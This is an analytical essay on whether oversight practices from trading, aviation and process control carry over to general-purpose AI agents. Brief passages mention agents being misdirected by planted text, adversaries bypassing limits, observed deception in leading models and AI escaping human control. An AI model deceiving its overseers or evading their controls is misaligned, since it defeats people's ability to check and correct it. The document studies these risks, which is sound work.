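# How far the automation of trading, aviation and process control predicts the oversight of general-purpose AI agents

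## What does the history of automation claim to tell us about AI agents?

Automation transfers work, and the decisions within it, from people to machines. Three industries automated extensively before anyone sold an AI assistant. Trading firms let software place and cancel orders faster than a person could read them, airlines let autopilots fly most of a route, and chemical plants let automatic controllers hold temperatures and pressures steady. In all three, people stopped making the individual decisions but kept their authority by setting limits beforehand, watching instruments, installing devices that stop the process when it leaves its safe range, and investigating accidents.

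Companies now sell AI systems that take actions as well as answer questions, and people cite the history of trading, aviation and process control to predict what will happen next. Optimists expect AI agents to follow the same course, with firms and regulators imposing engineered limits, monitoring and audits, many of them adapted from older practice, and people staying in charge without approving every step. Pessimists expect firms to remove people from the process because they are slow, and expect nothing adequate to replace them.

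Neither camp thinks people will keep approving everything an agent does. They disagree about whether the safeguards that replaced such approval in aviation and trading can also work for AI agents, which are a different kind of machine.

### What an agent is, and how people oversee one

A general-purpose AI agent is a system built on a general AI model that chooses and carries out many steps with software tools, on tasks its makers did not list in advance. The last condition matters most for the comparison, because an autopilot also acts by itself, but for a purpose its makers knew in advance.

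OpenAI's Dots are a current example. The company launched them in September 2026 and opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month on 2 December. A dot can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts its user connects (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* (CBS News) lists scheduling meetings, arranging travel, budgeting, debugging computer systems and writing software among the tasks. Each dot runs on its own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to *OpenAI Launches Autonomous AI Dots Agents For ChatGPT Users* (Kanchwala 2026).

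Oversight means the arrangements people use to monitor, limit, correct or stop an automated system before, during or after it acts. With a *human in the loop*, a person must approve each action before it happens. Under *supervisory control*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and may step in. People can also set limits in advance on what the system may act on and how far its actions may go. These limits form an *envelope* if they are enforced whatever action the system selects.

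Dots mix all of these. Purchases have a human in the loop. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026) described a Face ID check for every purchase and payment tokens used in place of the user's card. In OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot finds a price drop on a television its user bought, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request only once the user approves.

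Much of the other work runs under something closer to supervisory control. *Meet OpenAI's "dots"* (Fried, 2026) describes an arrangement in which the user sets a goal and some boundaries, and the dot works in the background and contacts the user when it needs attention. This supervision is looser than a pilot's. A pilot has the instruments in view, whereas a dot's user is probably doing something else, and the dot largely decides when to call the user in.

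The limits set in advance are the choice of apps and the user's rules on when a dot must ask before acting. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes a separate check before a dot acts.

So even a single product may have a human in the loop in some uses and not in others, and this can change as users loosen their rules. In *Useful Is Not Governable*, the newsletter writer meelod expects many deployments to drift that way. They begin as assistants and gain powers through changes that don't look reckless at the time. For example, someone connects a database, and then someone automates the final click because the manual step feels inefficient.

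Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, divide the subject differently, using "supervision" for the whole field and splitting it into control and oversight. Control takes place before or during operation and prevents failures, for example through a programmed constraint or a person with the authority to halt the machine. They use "oversight" more narrowly than most people do, for work that happens after the fact or at the level of management and policy. Oversight detects failures, repairs them, or gives firms a reason to avoid future ones. Examples include accident reporting, legal liability and the right to appeal an automated decision to a human.

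Some of this narrower oversight looks preventive, such as an alarm that flags unusual behaviour or a red team (testers who play the attacker) that finds a weakness before release. Preventive oversight always needs control as well, because a warning prevents harm only if somebody can act on it. A complete log of an agent's actions is useful for investigating what went wrong, but it helps stop the agent only if someone reads it in time and can shut the agent down.

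Control and after-the-fact oversight have different preconditions. Control needs either clearly defined limits or a person who can judge in real time what to allow. A car's fuel injection runs too fast for any person to supervise, but engineers can control it because they can specify how the system behaves and every situation in which the limits have to hold. Autopilots have specified altitudes, speeds and weather conditions for their use, and medical infusion pumps have permitted doses and flow rates. People also monitor both continuously, but Manheim and Homewood note that miscommunication and alert fatigue still lead to failures.

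Oversight after the fact works only if somebody can detect the failure and undo the damage. A bank can reverse a fraudulent transfer if it catches the fraud soon enough, but a sender can't take back an email that went to the wrong person.

### The case that control will follow

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the optimistic case at length in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool, that people can and should remain in control of it, and that this requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough. They don't mean that AI is minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

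Their argument about control starts with reasoning that pessimists could also accept in full. It sets aside two extremes. One is to rely on the model for safety by training it to have the right goals, and the other is to have a person second-guess every decision. They argue that approving every action loses most of the benefit of automation. Either the approver begins to approve actions without checking them, or the firm that keeps a real check loses business to a rival with a less safe product.

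What follows is where they differ. Between constant approval and blind trust, Narayanan and Kapoor find a large stock of methods that other fields already use:

- A fail-safe brings a malfunctioning system to a *safe state*, meaning a condition in which it does no further harm.
- A circuit breaker halts operations when some measured quantity crosses a threshold, as new curbs on trading did after the Flash Crash of 2010.
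- Least privilege, a rule from computer security, gives each program or person access only to what the task requires.
- Audits assess a system before release and at intervals afterwards, while monitoring catches departures from expected behaviour as they happen.
- Designers can make actions reversible, so that a late correction still counts.

They also draw on newer ideas from AI safety research, such as language models that judge proposed actions, systems that learn when to pass a decision to a person, and hierarchies in which simpler, more reliable AI systems oversee more capable ones. For the rare jobs that need superhuman speed, they point to nuclear reactor control, where narrow automatic tools handle the fast tasks and people keep control of the overall system. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of specifying tasks and controlling machines, much as factory work came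 to consist largely of tending equipment.

The last step in the argument is commercial. They write that "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense," with regulation to reinforce the market. They also expect that a system will have to perform reliably on minor tasks before anyone gives it important ones, so a robot that shoplifted when sent out for paperclips would not be given anything more important to do.

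This is a good answer to the common worry that ending step-by-step approval means ending control. The record of trading supports this answer. No one can approve every order in a fast market, and meelod, who is much more worried about agents, says that people there often exercise meaningful control before and around execution, by setting limits, approving strategies, responding to alerts and changing the system after failures.

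The argument has conditions, though, and several are explicit. It assumes that AI systems will not become meaningfully more capable than people working with AI assistance, and it excludes military AI. Its stated exceptions include a race between competitors, which could upset the usual pattern, and a deployer so large that its eventual bankruptcy would do little to make up for the damage.

The essay also relies on two points that it does not adequately support. The first is the claim that methods proven on traditional software are "equally applicable to AI". The essay lists these methods but does not examine what each one relied on. The second is the phrase "error prone". Although customers abandon a product that fails often, one that fails rarely but very badly can sell well for years, particularly when someone other than the buyer bears the loss.

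Agents have also reached the market sooner than one passage of the essay suggests. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that a major barrier to useful agents was the gap between what they could do and what they could do reliably, and gave travel booking as an example. By December 2026 OpenAI was selling, for $20 a month, an agent that makes travel arrangements. This does not refute them, because they considered such errands far less consequential than driving. They also expect new technology to take decades to spread even where safety is not at stake, because people and organisations change their habits slowly after a product goes on sale. But the product's release does mean that everyday errands already need the safeguards.

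### Four differences

People who argue the opposing case accept that the older safeguards worked, but attribute this to what the older machines were like. Agents, they say, are more general, more opaque and more exposed to opponents, and work in more open settings. Some of the clearest statements of this case come from people who find the comparison useful and want to know its limits.

meelod starts from Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes in 2012, and draws several lessons for agents from it. But a trading algorithm only submits and cancels orders, reads market data and manages positions, so a position limit has one clear meaning. For a general-purpose agent, the equivalent might be a cap on messages to outsiders, spending, access to private data or irreversible actions, and which of these matters depends on the setting.

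Manheim and Homewood argue that designers of a narrow application can define strict limits and enforce them in code, but that these limits suffice without human oversight only if the designers formalise every relevant system and every scenario in which a limit must apply. It is hard to see how anyone could do that for an agent with access to thousands of apps. They think it will be impossible to design controls that limit failures where the context changes or the scope of action is unbounded, at least until someone can build reliable models of the world with provable claims. They cite a 2025 paper by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues that goes further and argues that developers should never build fully autonomous agents.

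An AI agent's actions are harder to check than a trading system's. There are definite answers to whether a trading system bought or sold, at what price, in what quantity and within what limit. But an agent can use every tool correctly while pursuing the wrong goal, and can give a plausible explanation for a bad action. The harm may also be hard to see. Market losses show up in dollars, while a biased hiring screen or a misleading medical summary produces no such clear signal. meelod considers this the strongest objection to using finance as a model.

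Software is a middle case. Engineers can test code that an AI writes, and can sometimes prove that it has certain properties. But Manheim and Homewood argue that a person who watches the changes as they are made adds little, because even the developers of a complex system often do not know what a given change will do.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not deny that complex models are opaque. They describe a sepsis-prediction tool that looked accurate in its maker's own validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics for the condition. They take the tool's failure as a reason to expect slow adoption of complex models in dangerous work, though a pessimist would see a reason to doubt the audits. Both readings are fair, and which matters more depends on whether firms do delay adopting such models.

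A corroded valve can fail whether or not the alarm is on, but an AI agent that reads email and web pages will encounter text that somebody wrote to misdirect it. Manheim and Homewood list deliberate bypass by an adversary among the ways technical limits fail. The model inside the agent may be a second source of trouble. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that researchers have already observed some deceptive behaviour in leading models, and regard it as an important but ordinary engineering problem. If they are wrong, much of their case fails, since audits and granting trust in stages both assume that a system will behave afterwards much as it did under examination. This difference from earlier automation is clearer for refineries than for stock exchanges, where traders have always tried to fool one another.

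General-purpose AI agents work in more open settings than earlier automation did. An autopilot has an *operating domain*, the declared conditions in which it is meant to work and for which engineers assessed it. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* calls its product "always-on agents built to handle everything", which comes close to declaring that it has no such limits. Markets change too, but the same rules, instruments and types of data recur, while an agent's users phrase requests and combine tools in new ways.

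The agent also changes while people use it, and meelod warns that approval at one moment may not cover the system after a model update. This can happen quickly. Dots launched on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model. In November, Forlini reported, the company began to route tasks to models that use less computing power, starting with GPT-6.1 Terra, and it released two newer models the same month. A user who settled on a set of rules in September had based them on the behavior of a different system.

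Neither meelod nor Manheim and Homewood fully accept the pessimistic prediction. According to meelod, finance can suggest good questions but not a template, and the right counterpart to a circuit breaker may be a rollback, a rate limit or a decision not to deploy. Manheim and Homewood are hopeful about supervising limited, well-understood systems, but doubt that any form of supervision is sufficient for many of the autonomous systems now expected.

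### A test for the comparison

A past outcome predicts a new one only if the features that produced it are present again. Arguments from precedent often skip this check. Aviation's success in overseeing automation is evidence about AI agents only if the conditions behind that success also hold for them, and the claim that AI is different weakens the precedent only if the difference affects something the old safeguards needed.

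Manheim and Homewood use the example of a self-driving car to show how easily a needed feature can be lost. If something goes wrong, the car pulls over and waits for instructions, but this fail-safe relies on someone inside noticing. If the same car delivers parcels with nobody inside, the fail-safe may not work, even though the car's code has not changed.

Whether a safeguard from an older industry will work for AI agents depends on what made it work there and whether agents have that feature or an adequate substitute. For example, software has no steel wall like that of a reactor vessel, but it does have access permissions. Evidence is needed to show whether these can contain an agent well enough.

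The comparison can also fit some of a product's actions better than others. A dot's purchases resemble a trader's orders because each has a price and a payee, the money passes through a single point where it can be checked, and a refund is often possible. Its emails have none of these features. A cap on the number of emails would be easy to enforce, but that number is almost no guide to the harm any one of them could do.

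## How did oversight change in trading, aviation and process control?

As they automated, the three industries changed the role of their human checkers in different ways. Trading firms handed the checking of orders to software. Airlines dropped the flight engineer and kept both pilots. Chemical plants kept their operators and added a separate automatic system that shuts the process down if the operators and the ordinary controls both fail.

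### Trading

Traders in the old futures pits decided on each order, called it out and made the deal in person. (A future is a contract to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a later date.) By 2012, about 91.5% of trading on US futures exchanges was electronic. Software also generated many of the orders. In early 2010 it accounted for 51% of the volume in the E-mini, a future on the S&P 500 share index, and 69% in the euro future. These figures come from the *Concept Release on Risk Controls and System Safeguards for Automated Trading Environments* (2013), in which the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, asked the industry what further safeguards it needed.

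In trading, algorithms took over decisions about individual orders. A working group that advised the CFTC defined high-frequency trading partly by algorithms that act "for each individual transaction without human direction". One group of exchanges cut the round-trip time for a trade from 127 milliseconds in 2004 to 4.2 in 2011, while a person needs around 200 milliseconds to react to a light. People still chose the strategy, set limits on how much the firm could have at risk, and decided when to switch a program off.

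The most famous failure of this arrangement is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. Staff of the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, reconstructed it almost second by second in the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010).

At 2:32 p.m. in New York, on a day when prices were already falling, a large investor began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. A person had decided on the sale, but an algorithm handled the timing. It was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the order was filled. That rule is sensible when high volume means plenty of buyers, but that afternoon it didn't. High-frequency firms bought some of the contracts and then passed them rapidly among themselves. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but together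 ended up holding only about 200 more than before. This trading counted as volume, so the algorithm sold faster.

By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The pause was enough to bring buyers back, and the price began to rise when trading resumed. The program sold its other 40,000 contracts as the price recovered, which suggests that the selling alone did not cause the collapse.

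The main share indices had by then lost more than 5% within minutes, and the pause covered only the E-mini future. The New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in some shares under its own safeguard, which spread the trouble by sending orders to other exchanges that had fewer buyers and no similar rule. CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange, pointed out that several shares kept falling while the E-mini was already rising. Accenture, a large consulting firm, traded at one cent a share at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after the futures pause had ended. CME Group had an obvious interest in showing that its own market had recovered first, but the trade times support its point.

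People then repaired some of the damage by hand. That evening, officials from the exchanges agreed to cancel every trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at a price at least 60% away from the last one before 2:40. A sale at 59% below that earlier price still stood. The SEC initially counted 286 affected securities, and the staffs later reported that more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities had been cancelled.

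The main rules that followed in the United States were these:

- In 2010 exchanges began, as a trial, to pause trading in certain shares if the price moved 10% or more within five minutes.
- In November 2010 the SEC adopted the market access rule, which makes brokers check orders automatically before they reach an exchange.
- In April 2012 the CFTC told firms that clear futures trades to set limits on positions or order sizes, and to screen automated orders against those limits by automatic means.
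- In June 2012 it required futures exchanges to have controls of their own, including pauses and halts.
- In April 2013 price bands for individual shares came into force, with a five-minute pause if a price stays at the edge of its band.
- New market-wide halts now stop all share trading when the S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous day's close. The Chicago exchange adopted the same thresholds, so that shares and futures stop together.

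The last change closes the gap that had let shares fall while futures recovered. All of the changes took time. The exchanges filed their plan for price bands on 5 April 2011 (SEC, 2020), and the bands took effect almost three years after the crash.

The market access rule comes closest in this history to directly replacing the human check. Brokers that belong to an exchange have an identifier that lets them send orders to it. Some of them lent this identifier to fast-trading customers, whose orders then went straight to the market without passing through the broker's systems, a practice known as "naked" access. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, compared the practice to "giving your car keys to a friend who doesn't have a license". The broker was legally responsible for these trades, but sometimes had only the customer's word that anyone was checking them.

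The SEC (2010) adopted a rule that stopped brokers from letting customers send orders to the market unchecked. Brokers must now run automatic checks that block an order if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit or looks like a mistake. The SEC's guide for small firms, *Rule 15c3-5*, sets out what people still have to do. The broker must keep the checks under its direct and exclusive control, with narrow exceptions, and review them at least once a year. Its chief executive must certify every year that the checks comply with the rule. People therefore no longer review each order, but the chief executive is accountable for the checks.

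Exclusive control matters because each check takes time, and delays cost traders money. The CFTC reported that trading firms and brokers had begun to bargain over the checks, and it worried that competition would weaken them. If customers could choose their own checks, the fastest traders would probably choose the lightest ones.

The SEC proposed this rule on 19 January 2010, as The Trade reported, more than three months before the Flash Crash. The crash may have helped the rule pass, but the regulator had already seen the hazard. The rule did not end such failures. It was in force when Knight Capital made its losses in August 2012, and the SEC later fined the firm for breaking it.

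The market-wide halts stopped US share trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). No algorithm had gone out of control that month, but the halts depend only on price, so they work without anyone knowing why it is falling. Markets need oversight mainly for such periods of stress, and the SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) concluded that some kinds of automated trading may make those periods worse, although automated trading in general had improved many measures of how well markets work in normal conditions.

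### Aviation

Autopilots and flight computers took over most of the hand-flying on airliners during the twentieth century. During the cruise, which makes up most of a long flight, they hold the aircraft's height, speed and heading. The pilots supervise with the controls within reach, talk to air traffic control, and decide how to handle storms, failures and sick passengers. They still fly nearly all take-offs themselves.

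The number of people in the cockpit has changed much less steadily. Many early jets carried two pilots and a flight engineer, who looked after the engines, fuel, electrical supply and cabin pressure. Manufacturers began to automate these tasks, and from the mid-1960s some smaller jets flew with only two pilots. United Airlines received its first Boeing 737, which was designed for two pilots, in 1968, but Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner* recounts that union resistance forced the airline to fly the type with three people until 1981.

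The dispute came to a head in 1981 over a new jet, the McDonnell Douglas DC-9-80, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had approved for a crew of two. President Reagan appointed a three-member task force to settle it. The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* (1981) reports that he did so after a deal with the pilots' union that averted a walkout. The members had 120 days, during which they held ten days of public hearings, rode in cockpits on dozens of flights, and borrowed experts from NASA and the Air Force.

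The unions argued that a third crew member gave an extra margin when the workload was high, which they said happened often. Most did not claim that two-person crews were unsafe. They said that automated systems failed more than manufacturers admitted and sometimes added work, and that a third person could watch for other aircraft and help if a pilot collapsed. Manufacturers and airlines replied that the automation was reliable, that a third person with little to do would be bored and might distract the others, and that the way to deal with too many distractions was to keep them out of the cockpit.

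Both sides of the dispute over crew size cited statistics. A 1969 study by United and the union found that the third crew member noticed air traffic and procedural omissions that the pilots had not. A Boeing study found that jets with two-person crews were safer, but a critic from another airline accused Boeing of sorting the accidents in a way that favoured its conclusion. The task force reviewed these studies and then did its own analysis on unadjusted data. It also noticed that pilots tended to trust whichever crew size they were used to.

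McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf (1981), in *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement*, unanimously found the DC-9-80 safe with a crew of two and judged that a third person would not make it safer. They expected the same of the upcoming Boeing 757 and 767 and Airbus A310, if the FAA tested them properly, and asked for relief crews on very long flights. The new jets entered service with two-person cockpits, and the flight engineer's job disappeared as airlines retired the older types.

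This decision rested on a long operating record. By 1980 jets with two-person crews made 42% of US scheduled passenger departures, and US scheduled airlines had no fatal accident in more than four million passenger flights that year. McLucas and colleagues avoided claiming that smaller crews had caused the improvement in safety. But they could compare two large fleets flying in the same skies at the same time, and few decisions about automation have such good evidence.

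Flying has since become safer over the long run, with two pilots in the cockpit. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, counted 95 accidents to scheduled commercial flights in 2024, or 2.56 per million departures, up from 1.87 in 2023. The count includes serious injuries from turbulence. Ten of the accidents, or about one per 3.7 million departures, were fatal, killing 296 people.

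Manufacturers have now proposed having only one pilot at the controls. Under one plan, two pilots would still board the aircraft, but one would sleep during the cruise while the other flew alone. Under a later plan, a single pilot would fly from take-off to landing. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a group led by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre to study whether each plan would be as safe as the present arrangement.

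*Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) assessed the plan to let one pilot sleep while the other flies. The researchers described how two pilots handle a long list of situations, from a routine radio call to a fire, and then worked out what would change if only one were awake. They drew on published research, industry interviews, a large survey of European pilots and two sets of experiments in realistic simulators. One set, in an Airbus A320 simulator, studied sleepiness and boredom, and the other, in an A350 simulator, studied failures and emergencies. Each stretch of solo flying lasted 150 minutes, including the time to wake up and hand over, whereas current rules limit naps in the cockpit to 45 minutes.

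Some of the results were reassuring. Pilots who flew alone rated their workload during cruise as comfortable. Crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not it followed a stretch of solo flying, although in that test the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire began.

Four in five crews reported high fatigue during the stretch when one pilot flew alone while the other slept, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. Someone who has just woken up can think poorly for up to 35 minutes, so the procedure required the second pilot to wait before joining in. Most crews found this hard to obey, and several pilots called it unrealistic, especially when the captain was the one waiting. In theory, the hardest case was a sudden loss of cabin pressure. At 35,000 feet a person has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness, and a sleeping pilot would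 have to wake up, understand the danger and put on a mask within that time.

In an older simulation, pilots took a minute and a half on average to notice that a colleague had become subtly incapacitated. Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that could detect this as well as another pilot. Cameras and eye trackers pick up some signs, but a colleague can notice odd inputs or a change of skin colour, and can ask a question. Cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes, but that is often too late, and cargo flights may have no cabin crew. Toilet visits also become a safety problem, since the pilot on duty cannot leave the seat while the other is still half asleep.

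The study also found no substitute for cross-checking. In one experiment, a pilot handling a medical emergency alone chose an unsuitable airport to divert to. The error went uncorrected until the second pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together. An aircraft system could check some predictable tasks, but not every decision a pilot might have to make.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated", which is a weaker claim than that the plan is dangerous. The experiments had few participants, and manufacturers had not given the team details of the systems they hope will replace the second pilot. EASA limited the conclusion to current cockpit designs. But the burden of proof lay with those who wanted the change, and airline safety standards make that proof very hard to provide. To show directly, with 95% confidence, that solo cruising has no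 more than one fatal accident in 3.7 million flights, airlines would have to complete about 11 million such flights without a fatal accident. Nobody can run that trial in advance, so proponents have to show that each of the second pilot's tasks can be replaced, and the argument fails if even one cannot.

Historical data on lone pilots support the same conclusion. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites US accident records from 1980 to 1989. Airline pilots became incapacitated in flight 51 times, and each time the other pilot landed the aircraft safely. In charter and similar flights there were 32 such cases and 32 deaths, all on aircraft with one pilot. Charter flights differ from airline flights in other ways too, but having a second pilot clearly saved the 51 airline flights.

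This also explains why airlines could remove the flight engineer but so far not the second pilot. Much of the engineer's work was looking after machinery, and better machinery reduced that work. The second pilot is there partly to look after the first. Werfelman (2018) reported on a NASA study of different crew sizes that reached a related conclusion, that human adaptability was critical to recovering from abnormal events. European rules do allow a lone pilot on some small commercial aircraft, partly because fewer people would die in a crash. The amount of human oversight has depended on the stakes as well as on what the automation can do.

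EASA has not permanently ruled out single-pilot operations. It now wants manufacturers to develop "smart cockpit" systems, which would reduce workload and monitor pilots' alertness, and to prove them in ordinary two-pilot flights before they could replace a pilot. Gilbert, in *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations*, reported that the agency had expected this outcome.

### Process control

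An automatic controller in a refinery compares a measurement, such as the level of liquid in a vessel, with a target that engineers call the set point. It opens or closes a valve to bring the measurement closer to the target. A large site has thousands of these control loops, which run day and night without anyone approving individual valve movements.

Control-room operators choose the set points within ranges that engineers define. They also start the plant up, shut it down and deal with upsets. At these times the process is furthest from the steady state in which the control loops work best. When a measurement drifts too far, an alarm signals that the operator needs to act.

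A separate shutdown system backs up both the controllers and the operators. It usually has its own sensors, logic and valves, and is used only to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a fixed limit. Engineers keep it apart from the ordinary controls so that one fault is less likely to disable both. There are also relief valves, which open under pressure without any computer. Each of these is a *protection layer*, a safeguard meant to work even when the others have failed.

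Automation took over the routine adjustments in process control long ago and left the difficult ones to the operator. As a result, the plant depends most on the operator when the operator has the most to take in. Process control never had a single turning point like the end of the trading pits or the removal of the flight engineer.

Before the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994, the control system showed a valve as open when it was stuck shut. Lightning that morning had started a fire and upset several units, and the operators kept the unit with the stuck valve running. Liquid flowed into a vessel and could not get out. The relief valves opened, but this only sent the liquid towards the flare, the stack where a refinery burns off unwanted gas. A drum on the way overfilled because the refinery had earlier changed the system for emptying it without working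 out all the consequences. About five hours after the storm, a pipe broke and released some 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which exploded. Twenty-six people suffered minor injuries.

The Health and Safety Executive, the British regulator that investigated, found that two operators had received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds. Engineers call this an alarm flood. There were too many alarms, they were poorly prioritised, and the screens had no overview to show the operators that more was going into the vessel than was coming out. An extra alarm would not have helped, because the information was already somewhere on the list and the operators had no time to find it.

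Process plants responded by limiting the number of alarms. British industry guidance, first published in 1999, treats an average of about one alarm every ten minutes as acceptable for an operator in steady running. To follow it, a plant has to review each alarm, remove those that call for no action and rank the rest. Unlike the stock exchanges, the plants kept a person in the sequence and tried to make the operator's job manageable.

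### What the three have in common

In all three industries, people gave machines the decisions that were frequent, fast and similar to one another. People kept the decisions about goals and limits, such as which trading strategy to run, where to land a plane and how much a plant should produce. They also wrote the limits themselves, and until recently they wrote nearly all of the automation as explicit rules.

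Many of the safeguards came after accidents. Price bands followed the Flash Crash, and alarm guidance followed Milford Haven. But the SEC had proposed its market access rule before the crash, and no disaster prompted EASA's decision not to allow fewer than two pilots. In both cases the regulator could describe the hazard beforehand. Naked access let traders send orders to an exchange without going through a broker's checks, and pilots were known to fall ill.

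Where these industries learned from accidents, evidence had survived and the industry could recover. The exchanges had time-stamped records of every trade and could cancel the worst trades by the evening. The accident at Milford Haven wrecked the plant, but investigators still had a log of alarms and two operators who could describe what they had seen. An industry whose first serious accident destroyed its records, or was too large to recover from, could not have learned in this way.

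The whole comparison has a selection problem, since people cite trading, aviation and process control because automation succeeded there. Three successful industries would have good safeguards even if oversight caught up with automation only one time in ten, and in the other nine people gave up on the technology or lived with the damage. We therefore can't use these histories to estimate how often oversight catches up. They are much better evidence about how particular safeguards work and what each one needs in order to work.

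The same selection happened inside each industry. Engineers first automated what they could measure and control, and left the rest to people. How well machines did the work they were given is weak evidence of how well they would have done the remaining work, so the cases where automation stalled deserve more weight than they usually get. The clearest case is the second pilot. The aviation industry has decades of experience, excellent autopilots and strong commercial reasons to cut crews, but it has not yet found a replacement for the check that a second pilot provides.

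## Can an AI agent be specified and verified as an autopilot is?

Before an autopilot carries passengers, its maker has to write a *specification*, a statement of what the autopilot must and must not do that is precise enough for someone to check. The maker then has to show by proof, analysis or testing that the autopilot meets the specification, which engineers call *verification*. Pilots rely on this work whenever they supervise the autopilot. Because its proper behavior has been specified, they know what to expect and can tell when it is misbehaving.

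Nobody has specified and verified a general-purpose AI agent in the way that autopilots are. Companies could close part of the gap with more effort if regulators made them. The rest is harder to close because several steps of the method used for autopilots need something an agent lacks.

### How aircraft software gets approved

The work begins with hazards. Engineers go through the functions of the aircraft, list the ways each could fail, and class each failure by the worst it could do. In the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the regulator's guidance for makers of airliners, each class has a highest acceptable rate:

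| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | about 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | about 1 in a billion |

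The figure of one in a billion dates from Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and roughly estimated that faulty aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. They then assumed that an airliner had at most a hundred ways to fail catastrophically and divided that rate equally among them, which gave a limit of one per billion hours for each. The limit therefore came from estimates, not measurements. The FAA has kept it because airliners designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service. A stricter rule also applies, under which no single fault may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the fault seems.

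Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that, at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one in ten chance of experiencing a given failure of this kind at least once.

Rates like these suit parts that wear out, because engineers can measure how fast they do. Software doesn't wear out, and it fails when particular inputs expose a mistake that was there from the start. In a simple device, testers could find such mistakes by trying every possible state. A modern flight computer has too many states for that, as the FAA acknowledges, so its makers instead control how people write and check the software, with stricter controls where a failure could do more harm.

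The usual way to specify and verify autopilot software is to follow DO-178C, guidelines that the standards body RTCA and its European counterpart finished in 2011. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) reconstructs the reasoning behind them. The guidelines divide software into levels by the worst effect its failure could have on the aircraft. Level A has the strictest requirements, while Level E software, which can't affect safety, has no objectives to meet.

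Suppose the hazard analysis finds that an autopilot could push the nose down close to the ground. The safety engineers might require it to disconnect and sound a warning if the nose drops past some angle below some height. The software team then puts numbers on this in a high-level requirement. From Level C upwards, developers also write low-level requirements, detailed enough for a programmer to code from directly, according to Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*. Testers then feed the finished program values that should trigger the disconnection and others that fall just short.

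Records link all these steps. An inspector can trace a hazard down to the test, or a line of code back to the requirement it serves. If programmers add a requirement, they have to send it back to the safety engineers, who check whether it creates a new danger. Someone other than the author also does much of the checking. The previous edition, DO-178B, required this for 24 of its 66 objectives, according to Electronic Design's *DO-178C Enhances Safety-Critical Avionics Software Development*.

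### No fixed task, no fixed context

Specifying and verifying a system in this way starts from a known function. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) describes what happens without one, using the example of British police forces, which are now adopting general-purpose models after years of working with narrow AI tools such as face matching.

To build a face matcher, developers first decide on the task. They then collect pairs of photographs, label each pair as the same person or not, and train the model to classify more pairs correctly. Measuring the error rate takes little extra work, since everyone agrees on what an error is. A second police force that uses the tool for the same task can also learn from the first one's results.

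A general-purpose model writes free text on any subject, often with no agreed standard for judging whether it succeeded. A case summary can contain only correct facts and still mislead by omitting one. Relins and Birks argue that there can be no error rate without a standard, and that findings from one use apply poorly to others. They want police forces to stop using such models in operations until researchers have methods and evidence for each use.

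The argument applies to some of an agent's tasks better than to others. There is a clear answer to whether an agent booked the right flight on the right day, but not to whether it chose a good hotel or wrote a tactful email to a client.

Not knowing where an agent will be used matters as much as not knowing its task. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, distinguish two ways to judge safety. Traditional engineers work "downstream", where they know how people will use the machine. In the paper's example, a humanoid robot in a care home may have to touch frail people, so engineers limit its force. In a factory, the people most at risk are probably maintenance staff, and the most important safeguard may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they come near. AI companies mostly work "upstream", on what a model can do in any setting, such as helping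 someone make a biological weapon or escaping human control.

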